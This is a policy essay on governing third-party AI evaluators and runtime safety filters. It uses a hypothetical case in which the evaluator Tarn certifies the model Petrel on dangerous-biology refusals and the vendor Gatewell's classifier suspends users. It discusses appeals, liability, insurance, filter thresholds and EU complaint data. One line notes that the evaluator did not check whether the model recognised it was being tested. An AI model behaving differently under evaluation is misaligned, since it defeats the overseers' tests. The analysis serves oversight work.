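For decades Moody's and S&P dominated corporate bond ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch, which also charged the companies it rated. As Fitch gained business, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted default less accurately.

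Xia (2014), in *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?*, found that S&P's ratings of a company responded more closely to its credit risk after a competitor, Egan-Jones, began to rate the same company. Egan-Jones charged investors, who want accurate warnings, while S&P charged the issuers it rated. S&P's ratings may have improved because investors could now see when they were too generous.

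Hospitals can choose among several accreditors, and the choice seems to matter little. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compared hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with those accredited by a rival, DNV. Of 24 outcomes, only deaths from heart failure differed significantly, in the Joint Commission's favour. With 24 comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result. The study cannot show whether competition has lowered both accreditors' standards.

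Competition for developers' business is likely to lower evaluators' standards, but competing to find what another evaluator missed may raise them. A supervising agency can encourage this second kind of competition by assigning the evaluators itself and paying a second one to re-examine some of the first one's work. The second evaluator could earn a bonus for each serious error it finds, but the agency would have to confirm the errors because the bonus gives the evaluator a reason to exaggerate them.

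## Giving reasons, hearing appeals and assigning liability

A second evaluator can find the first one's mistakes only if the first recorded how it reached its verdict. Osier needs that record to appeal, and so does anyone who sues after an accident. Tarn's certificate for Petrel gave one figure, 96 percent, and no way to check it.

### What the record should contain

A good record would let a competent outsider rerun the evaluation and see which choices changed the result. California's AB 1405 partly meets this standard. According to CalMatters, the auditor must document the basis for its results and describe any material gaps in its access. The Act doesn't require the auditor to report disagreement among its staff or explain how it decided similar cases, which is what Osier would most like to know.

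Tarn could have left this record of the test it ran:

| Item | Tarn's entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does Petrel refuse at least 95% of 400 dangerous biology questions and at most 5% of 600 harmless ones? |
| Version and setting | Petrel 1.0 in a plain chat window, without web search, memory or Gatewell's filter |
| Method | Black-box access; one wording of each question; three assessors |
| Results | Dangerous questions: 372 plain refusals, 12 refusals that named a source for the answer, 16 answers. Harmless questions: 24 refusals |
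| Choice that decides the result | If the 12 count as refusals, Petrel scores 96% and passes. If they count as answers, it scores 93% and fails |
| Earlier decisions | Last month Tarn counted such replies as answers when it tested another developer's model. It has no written reason for treating Petrel differently |
| Dissent | One assessor would fail Petrel, because a novice could find the chapter in minutes |
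| Conflicts | Marlow chose Tarn and paid it $1 million. One employee owns Marlow shares and took no part in scoring |
| Confidence | High that the counts are correct; low that they predict behaviour in use |
| Limits | Tarn did not reword questions, check whether Petrel recognised the test, or see the version Marlow supplies to a drug company |
| Conclusion | No certificate until the agency rules on the 12 replies |

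Tarn already had all this information, so writing the record would have taken little work. The entry on earlier decisions would have been the most awkward to write, and Tarn might have noticed the inconsistency while writing it. The dissenting assessor's name should go to the agency but not to Marlow, which might otherwise ask for a different assessor next time.

### Publishing the record without giving away secrets

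Marlow will not want competitors to learn how its filters work, and nobody should publish the 16 dangerous questions that Petrel answered. The table above reveals neither, so it could be the public version. The transcripts could go in a confidential annex for the agency, with the most dangerous ones kept in a secure room open only to cleared reviewers.

California's SB 813 has a sensible rule for redacting the annual reports that IVOs must file. Under the final text on GovBuddy, an IVO may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what it removed and why, and keep the unredacted report for five years.

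The rule still lets the IVO judge its own redactions. The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness in its yearly audit. The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan suggests that the government would receive the same redacted report as the public. An official who sees only the redacted version cannot tell whether Marlow removed dangerous instructions or something merely embarrassing. The agency should always get the full text and have the power to restore anything Marlow had no good reason to remove.

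A company also needs to see the evidence against it. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to sell wind farm projects near a US Navy site in Oregon. Two years later, the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia held that due process entitled Ralls to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. If the Secretary of Commerce orders Petrel off the market, Marlow could expect at least the same rights.

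Osier's request is harder because it needs transcripts of a rival's model to prove unequal treatment. A cleared reviewer could read both sets of transcripts and tell Osier whether Tarn applied the same rule to each, without showing Osier any of Marlow's material. Courts do something similar in trade secret cases, where they often let a party's outside lawyers and experts read documents that the party may not see.

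### Appeal routes that already work

A stockbroker whom FINRA disciplines can appeal to a council inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal appeals court. The SEC considers the evidence afresh, and a fine or suspension generally does not take effect until it has decided. Expulsion was an exception, but in 2024 the appeals court in Washington stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the case. The court did so partly because the firm would probably have gone out of business before it could win. An evaluator's refusal could put a start-up out of business just as quickly.

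The private administrator of the universal service fund has a simpler system. A telephone company that disputes a bill first asks the administrator to reconsider, and then has 60 days to appeal to the FCC, which also decides afresh. The FCC's rules forbid the administrator to interpret an unclear rule and require it to ask the FCC instead. Such a requirement makes many appeals unnecessary. It would have made Tarn ask the agency about half-refusals before scoring either model.

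The EU's AI Act does not specify who hears appeals against notified bodies' decisions, so a member state might accept an appeals committee inside the notified body, with a national court as the only outside check. If the body acts for the Commission, *Meroni* also requires it to give reasons for its decisions, as the Commission must.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the federal district court in Washington would hear all challenges to emergency orders, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. A Texas developer could not take such a challenge to the Fifth Circuit.

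#### The Kentucky fee ruling

Sometimes the best way to challenge a private body is to challenge the agency that approved its choice. Churchill Downs, which runs the Kentucky Derby, did this over the fees that fund the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority. Congress had told the Authority to divide its costs between states "based on" the number of horses expected to start in races. From 2022 the Authority, with the FTC's approval, also counted prize money, which raised the bill for Kentucky, where prizes are large.

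Churchill Downs refused to pay in full and sued in December 2024. Meanwhile, a panel of the Authority ordered it to pay about $5.27 million or stop racing at four tracks, according to TrueNicks' *CDI Prevails Over HISA in Fee Assessment Litigation* (2026). On 1 April 2026, Judge Benjamin Beaton ruled the formula unlawful. He found that it broke the statute to the extent that it charged states according to their ability to pay. The Authority also defended the formula by arguing that prize money roughly tracked its costs, but Beaton found that reasoning arbitrary. He wrote that the FTC had "abdicated its duty" to check the work, and asked whether the Authority could so easily "launder its own arbitrary choices at the Commission".

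The ruling did not change the Authority's constitutional status, but it shows how much more administrative law can require of an agency than the private nondelegation doctrine does. Under *Consumers' Research*, the agency need only have had the power to reject what it approved, but the Administrative Procedure Act also requires it to have a lawful and rational explanation for the approval.

Churchill Downs won less than its press release implied. TDN's *Court Declares Previous Purse-Based Assessments “Unlawful”* (2026) reports that Beaton issued only a declaration, rejected the company's other legal theories and left the FTC's orders in place. The Authority had already dropped the formula in January. Churchill Downs could bear a 16-month case because it kept the disputed money in the meantime, whereas Osier would have spent those months without a product.

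Nine days earlier, an Iowa court had sent another of the FTC's fee approvals back for a better explanation. The FTC had written that a choice about who should pay was within "the discretion afforded to the Authority", and the judge could not tell whether the FTC had decided the question itself. If it had, he wrote, "the FTC should say so". The FTC did so in June in its *Order Reaffirming the Commission's Prior Order Approving the Assessment Methodology Rule Modification* (2026), which changed one sentence and kept the result.

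That victory had some substance because the FTC also restated reasons that a reader can dispute, such as that charging vets might discourage them from treating racehorses. An AI agency that approves Tarn's findings should give reasons of that kind each time, because otherwise a standard line about "independent review" would soon appear on every approval.

#### A timetable for AI

These examples suggest a three-step appeal process. First, evaluator staff who took no part in the original decision would reconsider it within 10 days. The agency would then decide afresh within 30 days, and a court could review the agency's decision. During the appeal, an unreleased model would stay off the market, and a model already on sale would stay on sale unless a public official ordered otherwise. A user whom a filter has blocked needs a much faster answer.

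### Who may contest an approval

All of these routes work best for a company that has received an unfavorable decision. Marlow will appeal if Tarn fails Petrel. If Tarn passes it, Marlow has no reason to appeal, and the people at risk may not know that a test took place. An evaluator who knows that only refusals lead to appeals has a reason to approve doubtful models.

US courts do little to correct this, because a claimant in federal court must show a concrete injury of their own. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed abortion challenged the Food and Drug Administration's decisions to make an abortion drug easier to obtain. The Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the case because the doctors neither prescribed nor used the drug. A suit by someone who fears that Petrel might help a terrorist would probably be dismissed too. Persuading a court to make the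 agency act is also difficult, because under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) courts presume that they cannot review a decision not to enforce.

Osier might have standing as a competitor because it loses customers to Petrel. The party best placed to challenge a lenient approval would then be a rival with a commercial motive, which would have no reason to object if it benefited from the same leniency.

English courts require only a "sufficient interest", which campaign groups can often show. Under the AI Act, anyone with grounds to think a developer has broken the rules may complain to the national authority that polices the market. EU environmental law goes further. Qualifying campaign groups, or 4,000 members of the public from at least five member states, can make an institution reconsider its own decision.

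Congress can let more people challenge a decision before an agency than could challenge it in court. For example, anyone may ask the US Patent Office to reconsider a patent on certain grounds, even someone who could not appeal the result to a court. An AI statute could likewise let anyone petition the agency to reopen an approval, and require the agency to answer in writing within 30 days.

Two conditions would meet most of developers' likely objection that rivals and campaigners could use petitions to delay every launch. A petition must offer specific evidence that the evaluator did not consider, and the approval stands while the agency reads the petition. The harder problem is that outsiders cannot see the confidential annex, which is likely to contain the best evidence. California has a public office that represents customers when utilities ask to raise their prices. A similar office for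 AI, with clearance to read the annex, could contest approvals on the public's behalf.

Insiders can also provide evidence. AB 1405 will let any individual report a registered auditor's misconduct to the state, and it bars auditors from punishing employees who do so. The state may then remove the auditor from its register, but AB 1405 has no procedure for reopening the audit. The agency should also be able to reopen an approval without a complaint, as the SEC can take up a FINRA case that nobody has appealed.

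### When an evaluator has to pay

An appeal can stop a dangerous model but cannot compensate people the model has already harmed. Those people would sue Marlow first and, if Marlow is bankrupt, seek compensation from Tarn.

The classic argument against holding Tarn liable comes from *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche* (1931), decided by New York's highest court. The accountants Touche, Niven & Co. missed about $700,000 of invented sales and certified that a rubber importer was worth just over $1 million when it was actually insolvent. They supplied 32 copies of the certificate, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders but without knowing which ones. Ultramares lent the importer money and lost it. Judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to let Ultramares sue for negligence, because allowing such suits could expose accountants who made a careless slip to liability "in an indeterminate amount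 for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

Cardozo did allow a claim for fraud, which a jury could infer from an audit so poor that it suggested the accountants did not genuinely believe their own certificate. Many American courts have since also allowed claims for careless mistakes, but only by people the auditor knew would rely on the report. An insurer that required Tarn's certificate before covering Petrel might qualify.

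*Ultramares* was about lost money, and courts are more willing to compensate physical injury. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a California woman slipped on her kitchen floor in new shoes with the *Good Housekeeping* seal. She claimed that the soles were dangerously slippery and that Hearst, the magazine's publisher, had never properly tested them. The appeal court let her sue for negligent misrepresentation because Hearst had used its reputation as a disinterested expert to encourage sales, and had profited from it. The court would not hold Hearst strictly liable, because Hearst would then have to pay for injuries caused by a single badly made pair, even if the shoe's design was sound.

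A company that bought Petrel because of Tarn's certificate, and whose staff were then hurt, could cite *Hanberry*. Victims of a biological attack would find that harder because they never saw the certificate. They would have to rely on a different principle. In many states, someone who takes on a job for someone else, and should realize that strangers' safety depends on it, may owe those strangers reasonable care.

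They would also have to prove that a careful test would have prevented the attack. That is difficult if Marlow could have released Petrel whatever Tarn said, but much easier under the imaginary statute, which requires the certificate before release. Giving an evaluator's judgment more legal force therefore makes the evaluator more likely to be liable for it.

#### The breast-implant cases

Courts have examined these questions most thoroughly in the litigation over Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier unconnected with the firm that certified the Brumadinho dam. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never inspected its business records or had an implant examined. PIP became insolvent after the French authorities discovered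 the fraud in 2010.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. She argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. The German courts asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, what the medical devices directive required, and it answered in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017).

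The judges held that notified bodies' work is meant to protect patients, but that the bodies have no general duty to make surprise visits, examine products or read business records. But once there is evidence that a product may break the rules, the body must take "all the steps necessary". Whether patients can claim compensation depends on national law. The directive required notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but the judges held that this alone gave patients no right to be paid.

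Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim later that year. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, it accepted that a notified body can in principle be liable for breaching these duties.

French courts disagreed about the same inspections. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013. An appeal court reversed that judgment in 2015, and the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned the reversal in 2018, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021). In February 2021, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first French appeal court to hold the certifier responsible. PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made, and the judges thought this should have prompted surprise inspections, which would have uncovered the fraud. They awarded €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women, about €39 million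 in all, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). Two years later, the same court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

The Cour de cassation ruled on four of the cases on 25 May 2023, and each side could again cite parts of the outcome in its favour. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the court had definitively confirmed the certifier's responsibility. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) stressed that the court had quashed all or part of the appeal judgments and sent the matter to Lyon. The company also points out that the criminal courts had treated it as one of PIP's victims.

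The two accounts are compatible, because accepting that a certifier was at fault does not settle how much harm the fault caused. One appeal court had blamed TÜV Rheinland for PIP's use of the EU safety mark from April 2001, even though it found that the fraud began in late 2002 and that the certifier should have noticed it at an audit in November 2004. The Cour de cassation (2023) held that this was a contradiction. A certifier can hardly be responsible for the period before a careful certifier would have noticed a problem.

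#### What the cases mean for an AI evaluator

Under the Court of Justice's rule, an evaluator's duty to investigate begins when it finds suspicious evidence, so an evaluator that never opens the records may never have that duty. The French judges avoided this problem by asking what the certifier should have noticed. A mandate can avoid it more reliably by listing the records the evaluator must compare at every audit.

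Computing power is the frontier developer's equivalent of PIP's gel. If Marlow bought enough to train three large models but declared only two, Tarn should ask what happened to the rest. EU law now requires notified bodies to make surprise visits to makers of higher-risk medical devices at least once every five years, but AI developers would need visits far more often.

The timetable also shows that evaluators need to keep records for longer than the Californian laws require. SB 813 sets a five-year period for unredacted reports. If TÜV Rheinland had destroyed its papers on the 2004 audit after five years, they would have been gone some months before the fraud was discovered. Under AB 1405's ten-year period, it would have kept them until late 2014, when the first appeal was still undecided. Twenty years would be safer, and transcripts cost little to store.

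### Immunity, safe harbours and insurance

Evaluators' case for immunity is that the harm they could be liable for far exceeds their fees. Suppose Tarn earns $1 million per evaluation, and there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that its carelessness will let through a model that does $1 billion of damage. Its expected liability is $500,000, or half its fee, before it has paid any staff. A firm facing that liability might leave the market, fail every difficult model, or fill its reports with so many disclaimers that they are useless. Courts give FINRA immunity from damages for its regulatory work, but the SEC closely supervises FINRA, and FINRA's decisions can be appealed. An evaluator hired by a developer and supervised by no agency has a much weaker claim to immunity.

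The argument against immunity is that the threat of a lawsuit can still deter when a regulator has lost interest. In the PIP cases, the manufacturer was also insolvent, so its certifier was one of the few defendants able to pay. But neither a lawsuit nor a fine can recover more from Tarn than it owns.

A cap on damages for ordinary negligence is a reasonable compromise. In 2002 Congress capped the liability of makers of approved anti-terrorism technology for an attack at the amount of insurance the government requires them to carry. With a $20 million cap, Tarn's expected liability in the example falls from $500,000 to $10,000. Tarn can afford that, but it is only 2 percent of the expected harm, so the cap makes sense only if back-checks and the threat of losing the licence provide the rest of the deterrent. The cap should not protect an evaluator that invents or hides results.

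A safe harbour for the developer is harder to justify, because Marlow knows more about Petrel than Tarn does, earns far more from it and can still fix it after the test. If a certificate protected Marlow from lawsuits, Marlow would have less reason to look for the faults that Tarn missed. Supporters say that legal protection would persuade more companies to submit to voluntary evaluation, and that a company that followed expert advice deserves some credit. Legislators who want to offer a reward could let a jury hear about the evaluation, as California now does. If they insist on a presumption of reasonable care, like the one in an early draft of SB 813, it should not apply if the developer withheld information or changed the model.

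By contrast, the EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, expressly cover software and let injured people claim from the manufacturer without proving fault. Evaluators are not among the businesses the rules make liable, so claims against them will still depend on national law.

Insurance can cover an evaluator's honest mistakes, but not its frauds, and not without limit. Three features of the usual professional policy cause trouble here:

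- It pays only for claims that someone makes while the policy is in force, so Tarn would need cover that continues for years after it stops trading.
- It has a yearly limit, which one faulty test used on eight developers' models could exhaust.
- The insurer can decline to renew it, and since January 2026 American insurers have had standard clauses for excluding generative AI from general business policies.

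No ordinary insurance policy would cover a pandemic. The nearest precedent is nuclear power in the United States, where each site must carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident exceeds that coverage, all reactor operators contribute to a pool that brings the total to about $16 billion. Frontier developers could finance a similar pool, since they create the risk and earn most of the revenue. Tarn would then need to insure only its own capped share.

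## Safety controls run by outside vendors while a system is in use

Developers use runtime controls to prevent harm, whereas insurance and lawsuits deal with harm that has already happened. Developers often buy these controls from outside vendors. In the Petrel story, the filter that suspended the vaccine researcher's account came from one such vendor, Gatewell.

### What vendors supply

A content classifier is usually a small model that scores each question or answer, say from 0 to 1, on how likely it is to belong to a forbidden category. An agent monitor scores the steps that an AI agent takes, such as running a command or sending a payment, and may pause the agent. Identity and age checks compare a document with a photograph of the user, or estimate the user's age from their face. Selling age checks has become lucrative, according to The Star's *The Internet is starting to card everyone*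 (2026).

Most of these controls depend on a threshold. If Gatewell sets its threshold at 0.70, a question that scores 0.71 gets no answer, while one that scores 0.69 gets a full answer. If 40 developers use Gatewell's filter at that setting, the threshold works as a rule for all their users, perhaps many millions of people, and a blocked user who switches to another product may meet the same filter. Each developer could choose a different threshold, but most would probably keep Gatewell's because they would have to justify a looser one after an accident. Gatewell could change the rule for all 40 overnight with a software update.

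### Which legal duties apply

#### A company buys the control for itself

US law leaves this case mostly to contract. Marlow and Gatewell owe the researcher no constitutional due process because there is no state action, and a developer's terms of service usually let it suspend accounts. But consumer protection law restricts what a company may say about its controls. In October 2026 Florida's Attorney General sued the messaging platform Discord over its child-safety claims and age verification, alleging negligence and deceptive practices (McConvey, 2026, *Florida Attorney General sues Discord, claims messaging site is ‘public nuisance’*). If such claims succeed, a developer could be liable for exaggerating how well a filter works, even if a vendor supplied the filter.

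#### A law requires the control

Statutes usually put the duty for these controls on the company that runs the service. Australia requires ten social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to keep out users under 16, with fines of up to A$49.5 million, according to Techdirt's *age verification* page. California passed laws in September 2026 that extend age checks to AI chatbots (McConvey 2026, *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*).

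A company that faces a large fine for admitting a child, and none for wrongly excluding an adult, has a reason to set its age-check threshold too strictly. A legislature can correct this by limiting both kinds of error. Enforcement also has to be even. In *Uneven age check enforcement has warped UK's online adult content market*, Burt (2026) reports a complaint from Aylo, which owns Pornhub, that patchy enforcement of Britain's age checks sends users to sites that ignore them. Aylo has a commercial interest in saying so, but the incentive is real, since a company that complies may lose customers to one that does not.

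In the United States, users can challenge the statute itself, usually on free speech grounds. These challenges are difficult, at least for age checks on pornography, because in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring such checks.

#### A government agency deploys the control

An agency owes due process if its decision takes away someone's liberty or property, which can include a public job or a welfare benefit. Buying the control from a vendor does not remove that duty. For example, a state that used an identity check to decide who could receive disability payments would owe a hearing to the people it refused. But a state university that supplied Petrel to its staff would probably not owe the researcher a hearing over one blocked question, because she has no property right in a chatbot's answer.

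### When the vendor's score is the decision

EU data protection law can also impose duties directly on the vendor. SCHUFA, a private German company, scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

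Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court (the CJEU) held that producing a credit score was itself such a decision because lenders drew "strongly" on it. A German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan to someone whose score was too low.

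The judges were concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The vaccine researcher has the same problem with Marlow and Gatewell.

Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the ruling extends Article 22 to service providers that supply scores. If the researcher worked in Germany, Gatewell kept a risk score for her account, and Marlow automatically suspended any account whose score rose too high, she would have a good argument against Gatewell. Her argument about the single blocked question is weaker, because Gatewell scored the text, not her, and losing one answer may not affect her significantly enough for Article 22 to apply.

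Article 22 still allows automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. In any of these cases, the researcher could ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the result. She could also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The power to reject was enough in *Consumers' Research*, but the CJEU also looked at what lenders did with the score in practice. Marlow would therefore gain little in the EU from a contract clause calling Gatewell's scores "advisory". Marlow would be safer if its own staff examined each proposed suspension and regularly rejected some.

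### Secret algorithms in American public decisions

#### Houston's teacher scores

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated teachers partly by a score that the software company SAS calculated from their pupils' test results. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS kept its code secret even from the district, which never checked the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them, despite having much better access than any teacher.

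In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go forward. He relied on an earlier case in which an appeal court overturned the government's dismissal of two air traffic controllers over drug tests. Their urine samples no longer existed, so they could not have them retested. Smith thought the teachers' case was even stronger in one respect, because a drug test detects a physical substance while SAS claimed to measure "effectiveness".

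Mistakes were also hard to correct. The district had told teachers that recalculating one score would mean paying SAS to rerun the whole district's analysis, which might change everyone else's score.

Smith did not order SAS to reveal its code. He wrote that the remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". He also rejected the claim that the scores were irrational, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The ruling therefore protects teachers' ability to check their scores much more than it protects them from a poor measure. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the district later agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently test or challenge.

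#### Idaho's care budgets

Idaho used its own software to set yearly care budgets for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the US District Court for the District of Idaho described how the state built it. Officials began with 3,512 people's records, but so many contained errors or gaps that the software could use only 733. The state estimated that the software would give up to 15 percent of people too little. It knew it should recalibrate the software every year but had not done so. Staff used to reconsider some budgets by hand, and they raised 62 percent of those.

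In this case, the secret was a publisher's copyrighted booklet of about 20 pages, which assessors used to score each person's abilities. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The state let people look at their answers but not copy them or use the booklet at an appeal hearing. The publisher feared that if the booklet became public, it would lose sales and people would prepare for the questions.

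Judge B. Lynn Winmill held that the risk of uncorrected errors outweighed these concerns. A protective order could cover the booklet, and people would usually need only the scoring pages. He also ordered the state to test its software, write down the standard for appeals, give reasons, and ensure that everyone who appealed had competent help. In 2023, another judge in the case rejected a similar ban on seeing the manual for a tool that Idaho was considering. The state would have to release the manual or choose another tool, according to ACLU of Idaho (2023).

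#### A risk score in a Wisconsin sentence

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The COMPAS program rated him at high risk of reoffending, and the judge mentioned that rating when refusing probation. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, would not disclose how the program weighed the factors in its ratings.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld Loomis's sentence. The sentencing judge had other reasons for the sentence and said it would have been the same without the COMPAS score. Loomis could also check the 21 answers about his criminal record that the report listed. The court ruled that a COMPAS score must never be the deciding factor, and that each report must warn judges about the secret weights, the lack of a validation study in Wisconsin, possible racial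 bias and the need for regular monitoring.

Loomis lost mainly because the score was one reason among several, whereas in Houston a score could determine whether a teacher kept a job. The Wisconsin warnings are a weak safeguard because a judge who reads that a score may be biased still does not know how much to discount it, and a defendant who can check the answers behind the score cannot find an error in how they are weighted. An agency that uses a vendor's AI control to decide about jobs or benefits should follow the Houston settlement and act only on results that the affected person can have tested.

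### How a small error rate affects many people

Suppose Petrel handles 10 million sessions a day, of which 100 are dangerous. Suppose also that Gatewell's filter flags 95 percent of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest.

- Correct flags: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- Dangerous sessions missed: 100 − 95 = 5
- Wrong flags: 9,999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 50,000

Only 95 of about 50,095 flags, or roughly one in 527, are correct, because harmless sessions outnumber dangerous ones by about 100,000 to one. Gatewell could still truthfully advertise that its filter catches 95 percent of dangerous sessions and clears 99.5 percent of harmless ones.

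How Marlow responds to a flag therefore matters. Withholding an answer from each of 526 harmless users to stop one dangerous user may be reasonable if the danger is a biological weapon, but suspending all 527 accounts is much harder to defend. The false flags would also fall repeatedly on the same people, because a vaccine researcher, for example, asks about pathogens every day.

#### Staff needed for appeals

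The number of reviewers on duty each day is:

wrong flags × share of users who appeal × minutes per appeal ÷ minutes each reviewer works

If 10 percent of wrongly flagged users appeal, Marlow receives 5,000 appeals a day. If each appeal takes 15 minutes and each reviewer spends seven hours a day on appeals, Marlow needs about 179 reviewers on duty (5,000 × 15 ÷ 420). The filter runs every day of the year, but a full-time employee works about 220 days, so Marlow must employ about 297 people. If only 1 percent appeal, it needs 30. Having a person check every flag before it took effect would require nearly 3,000 employees.

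Few of those people could judge a question about vaccine research in 15 minutes. Marlow might send most appeals to general reviewers and the difficult ones to a small group of biologists, but the difficult ones would then probably take longer.

#### Moving the threshold

Lowering the score at which the filter blocks a session catches more dangerous sessions and more harmless ones. Suppose Gatewell offers three settings:

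| Setting | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Dangerous sessions missed per day | Wrong flags per day | Reviewers on duty if 10% appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 99% | 2% | 1 | 200,000 | 714 |
| Middle | 95% | 0.5% | 5 | 50,000 | 179 |
| Lenient | 80% | 0.05% | 20 | 5,000 | 18 |

Moving the filter from its lenient to its middle setting catches 15 more dangerous sessions but adds 45,000 wrong flags, or 3,000 for each extra session caught. Moving from the middle to the strict setting catches four more and adds 150,000 wrong flags, or 37,500 for each. Whether a stricter setting is worthwhile depends on how much harm a dangerous session is likely to do. Gatewell's engineers can measure the error rates, but they have no special authority to decide how many researchers to block in order to stop one attacker. If a law requires the filter, a public authority should set the acceptable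 range of error rates.

A second check can improve both sides of the tradeoff. If a slower and more expensive classifier reread every flagged session, confirming 95 percent of the dangerous ones and clearing 95 percent of the harmless ones, about 90 correct flags and 2,500 wrong ones would remain. Nine reviewers could handle the appeals, which is far better than under the lenient setting. These figures depend on the two classifiers making independent mistakes, which is unlikely if Gatewell trained both on the same examples.

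### Europe's complaint system for online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the largest working example of appeals against automated decisions about users. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must tell the user why and consider any complaint free of charge. The user can also go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. The platform pays the body's costs and must cooperate in good faith, but it does not have to follow the decision.

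Platforms mostly use the Digital Services Act to review their own rules. In the first half of 2025, 99 percent of moderation decisions enforced a platform's terms and conditions, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The table combines the Commission's figures with platform data that Maynard analysed in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* and results from one dispute body, Appeals Centre Europe, in its *Transparency Report* (2026).

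| Type of review | Period | Decisions | Share against the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms' own complaint systems (European Commission) | First two years | 165 million | 30% |
| Platforms' own complaint systems (Maynard) | July to December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39% |
| Dispute bodies (European Commission) | January to June 2025 | Over 1,800 disputes reviewed | 52% of closed cases |
| Dispute bodies (Maynard) | July to December 2025 | 7,770 | 85.5% |
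| Appeals Centre Europe, where it saw the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | About 2,900 | 59% |

People are more likely to appeal if they think they have a good case, so these figures are not error rates for moderation as a whole. The rates also vary widely between companies. The shopping site SHEIN reversed 93.5 percent of the decisions that users complained about, while YouTube reversed 9.6 percent.

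Default decisions probably explain much of the 85.5 percent figure. If a platform does not send the disputed content, a dispute body may decide for the user by default. Appeals Centre Europe made 72 percent of its decisions this way. It found against platforms in 88 percent of cases including defaults, but in 59 percent of cases where it could see the content.

#### Winning without getting the account back

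Suspended users, whose position is closest to the vaccine researcher's, have fared worst. Appeals Centre Europe accepted more than 5,000 disputes about suspended accounts but received the content it needed in fewer than 150. It overturned the suspension in about a third of those cases. Its decisions across all types of dispute took an average of 65 days.

Even when a dispute body decides in a complainant's favour, the platform may not act on the decision. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report that cases before one such body, User Rights, ended as it recommended almost 90 percent of the time at TikTok but about 13 percent at Meta. Some of them work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, so both groups would benefit if more people used the system. RTÉ reported that Appeals Centre Europe knew of only a "handful of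 cases" in which platforms had carried out its decisions on harmful posts they had left up.

Very few users take their disputes to an outside body. They submitted 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided themselves. Platforms also suspended users 1.65 million times, mostly on YouTube, for making clearly unfounded complaints. Some limit on abusive complaints is necessary, but fear of a further penalty may discourage people with good cases.

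#### What an AI developer should copy

The researcher probably could not use the DSA's complaint routes, because they cover platforms that spread users' content to the public, and Petrel answers her privately. Marlow could still offer similar complaint rights in its terms of service, or a legislature could require them.

The requirement to give reasons and the free complaint process are worth copying unchanged, but the outside decision should bind the developer and come within days. A default rule needs limits where the danger is a biological weapon. If Marlow failed to send the evidence in time, the researcher should get her account back, but the filter could keep blocking the disputed question until a biologist had read it.

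A developer should also expect to lose a far larger share of appeals than the platforms do. In the Petrel calculation, 99.8 percent of flags are wrong, so careful reviewers would reverse nearly every appealed flag if the people who appealed were typical of those flagged. If reviewers reversed only 39 percent, about 3,000 harmless users a day would appeal and remain blocked. A low reversal rate at Marlow would therefore suggest that the reviewers were deferring to the filter.

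### What the vendor's contract should require

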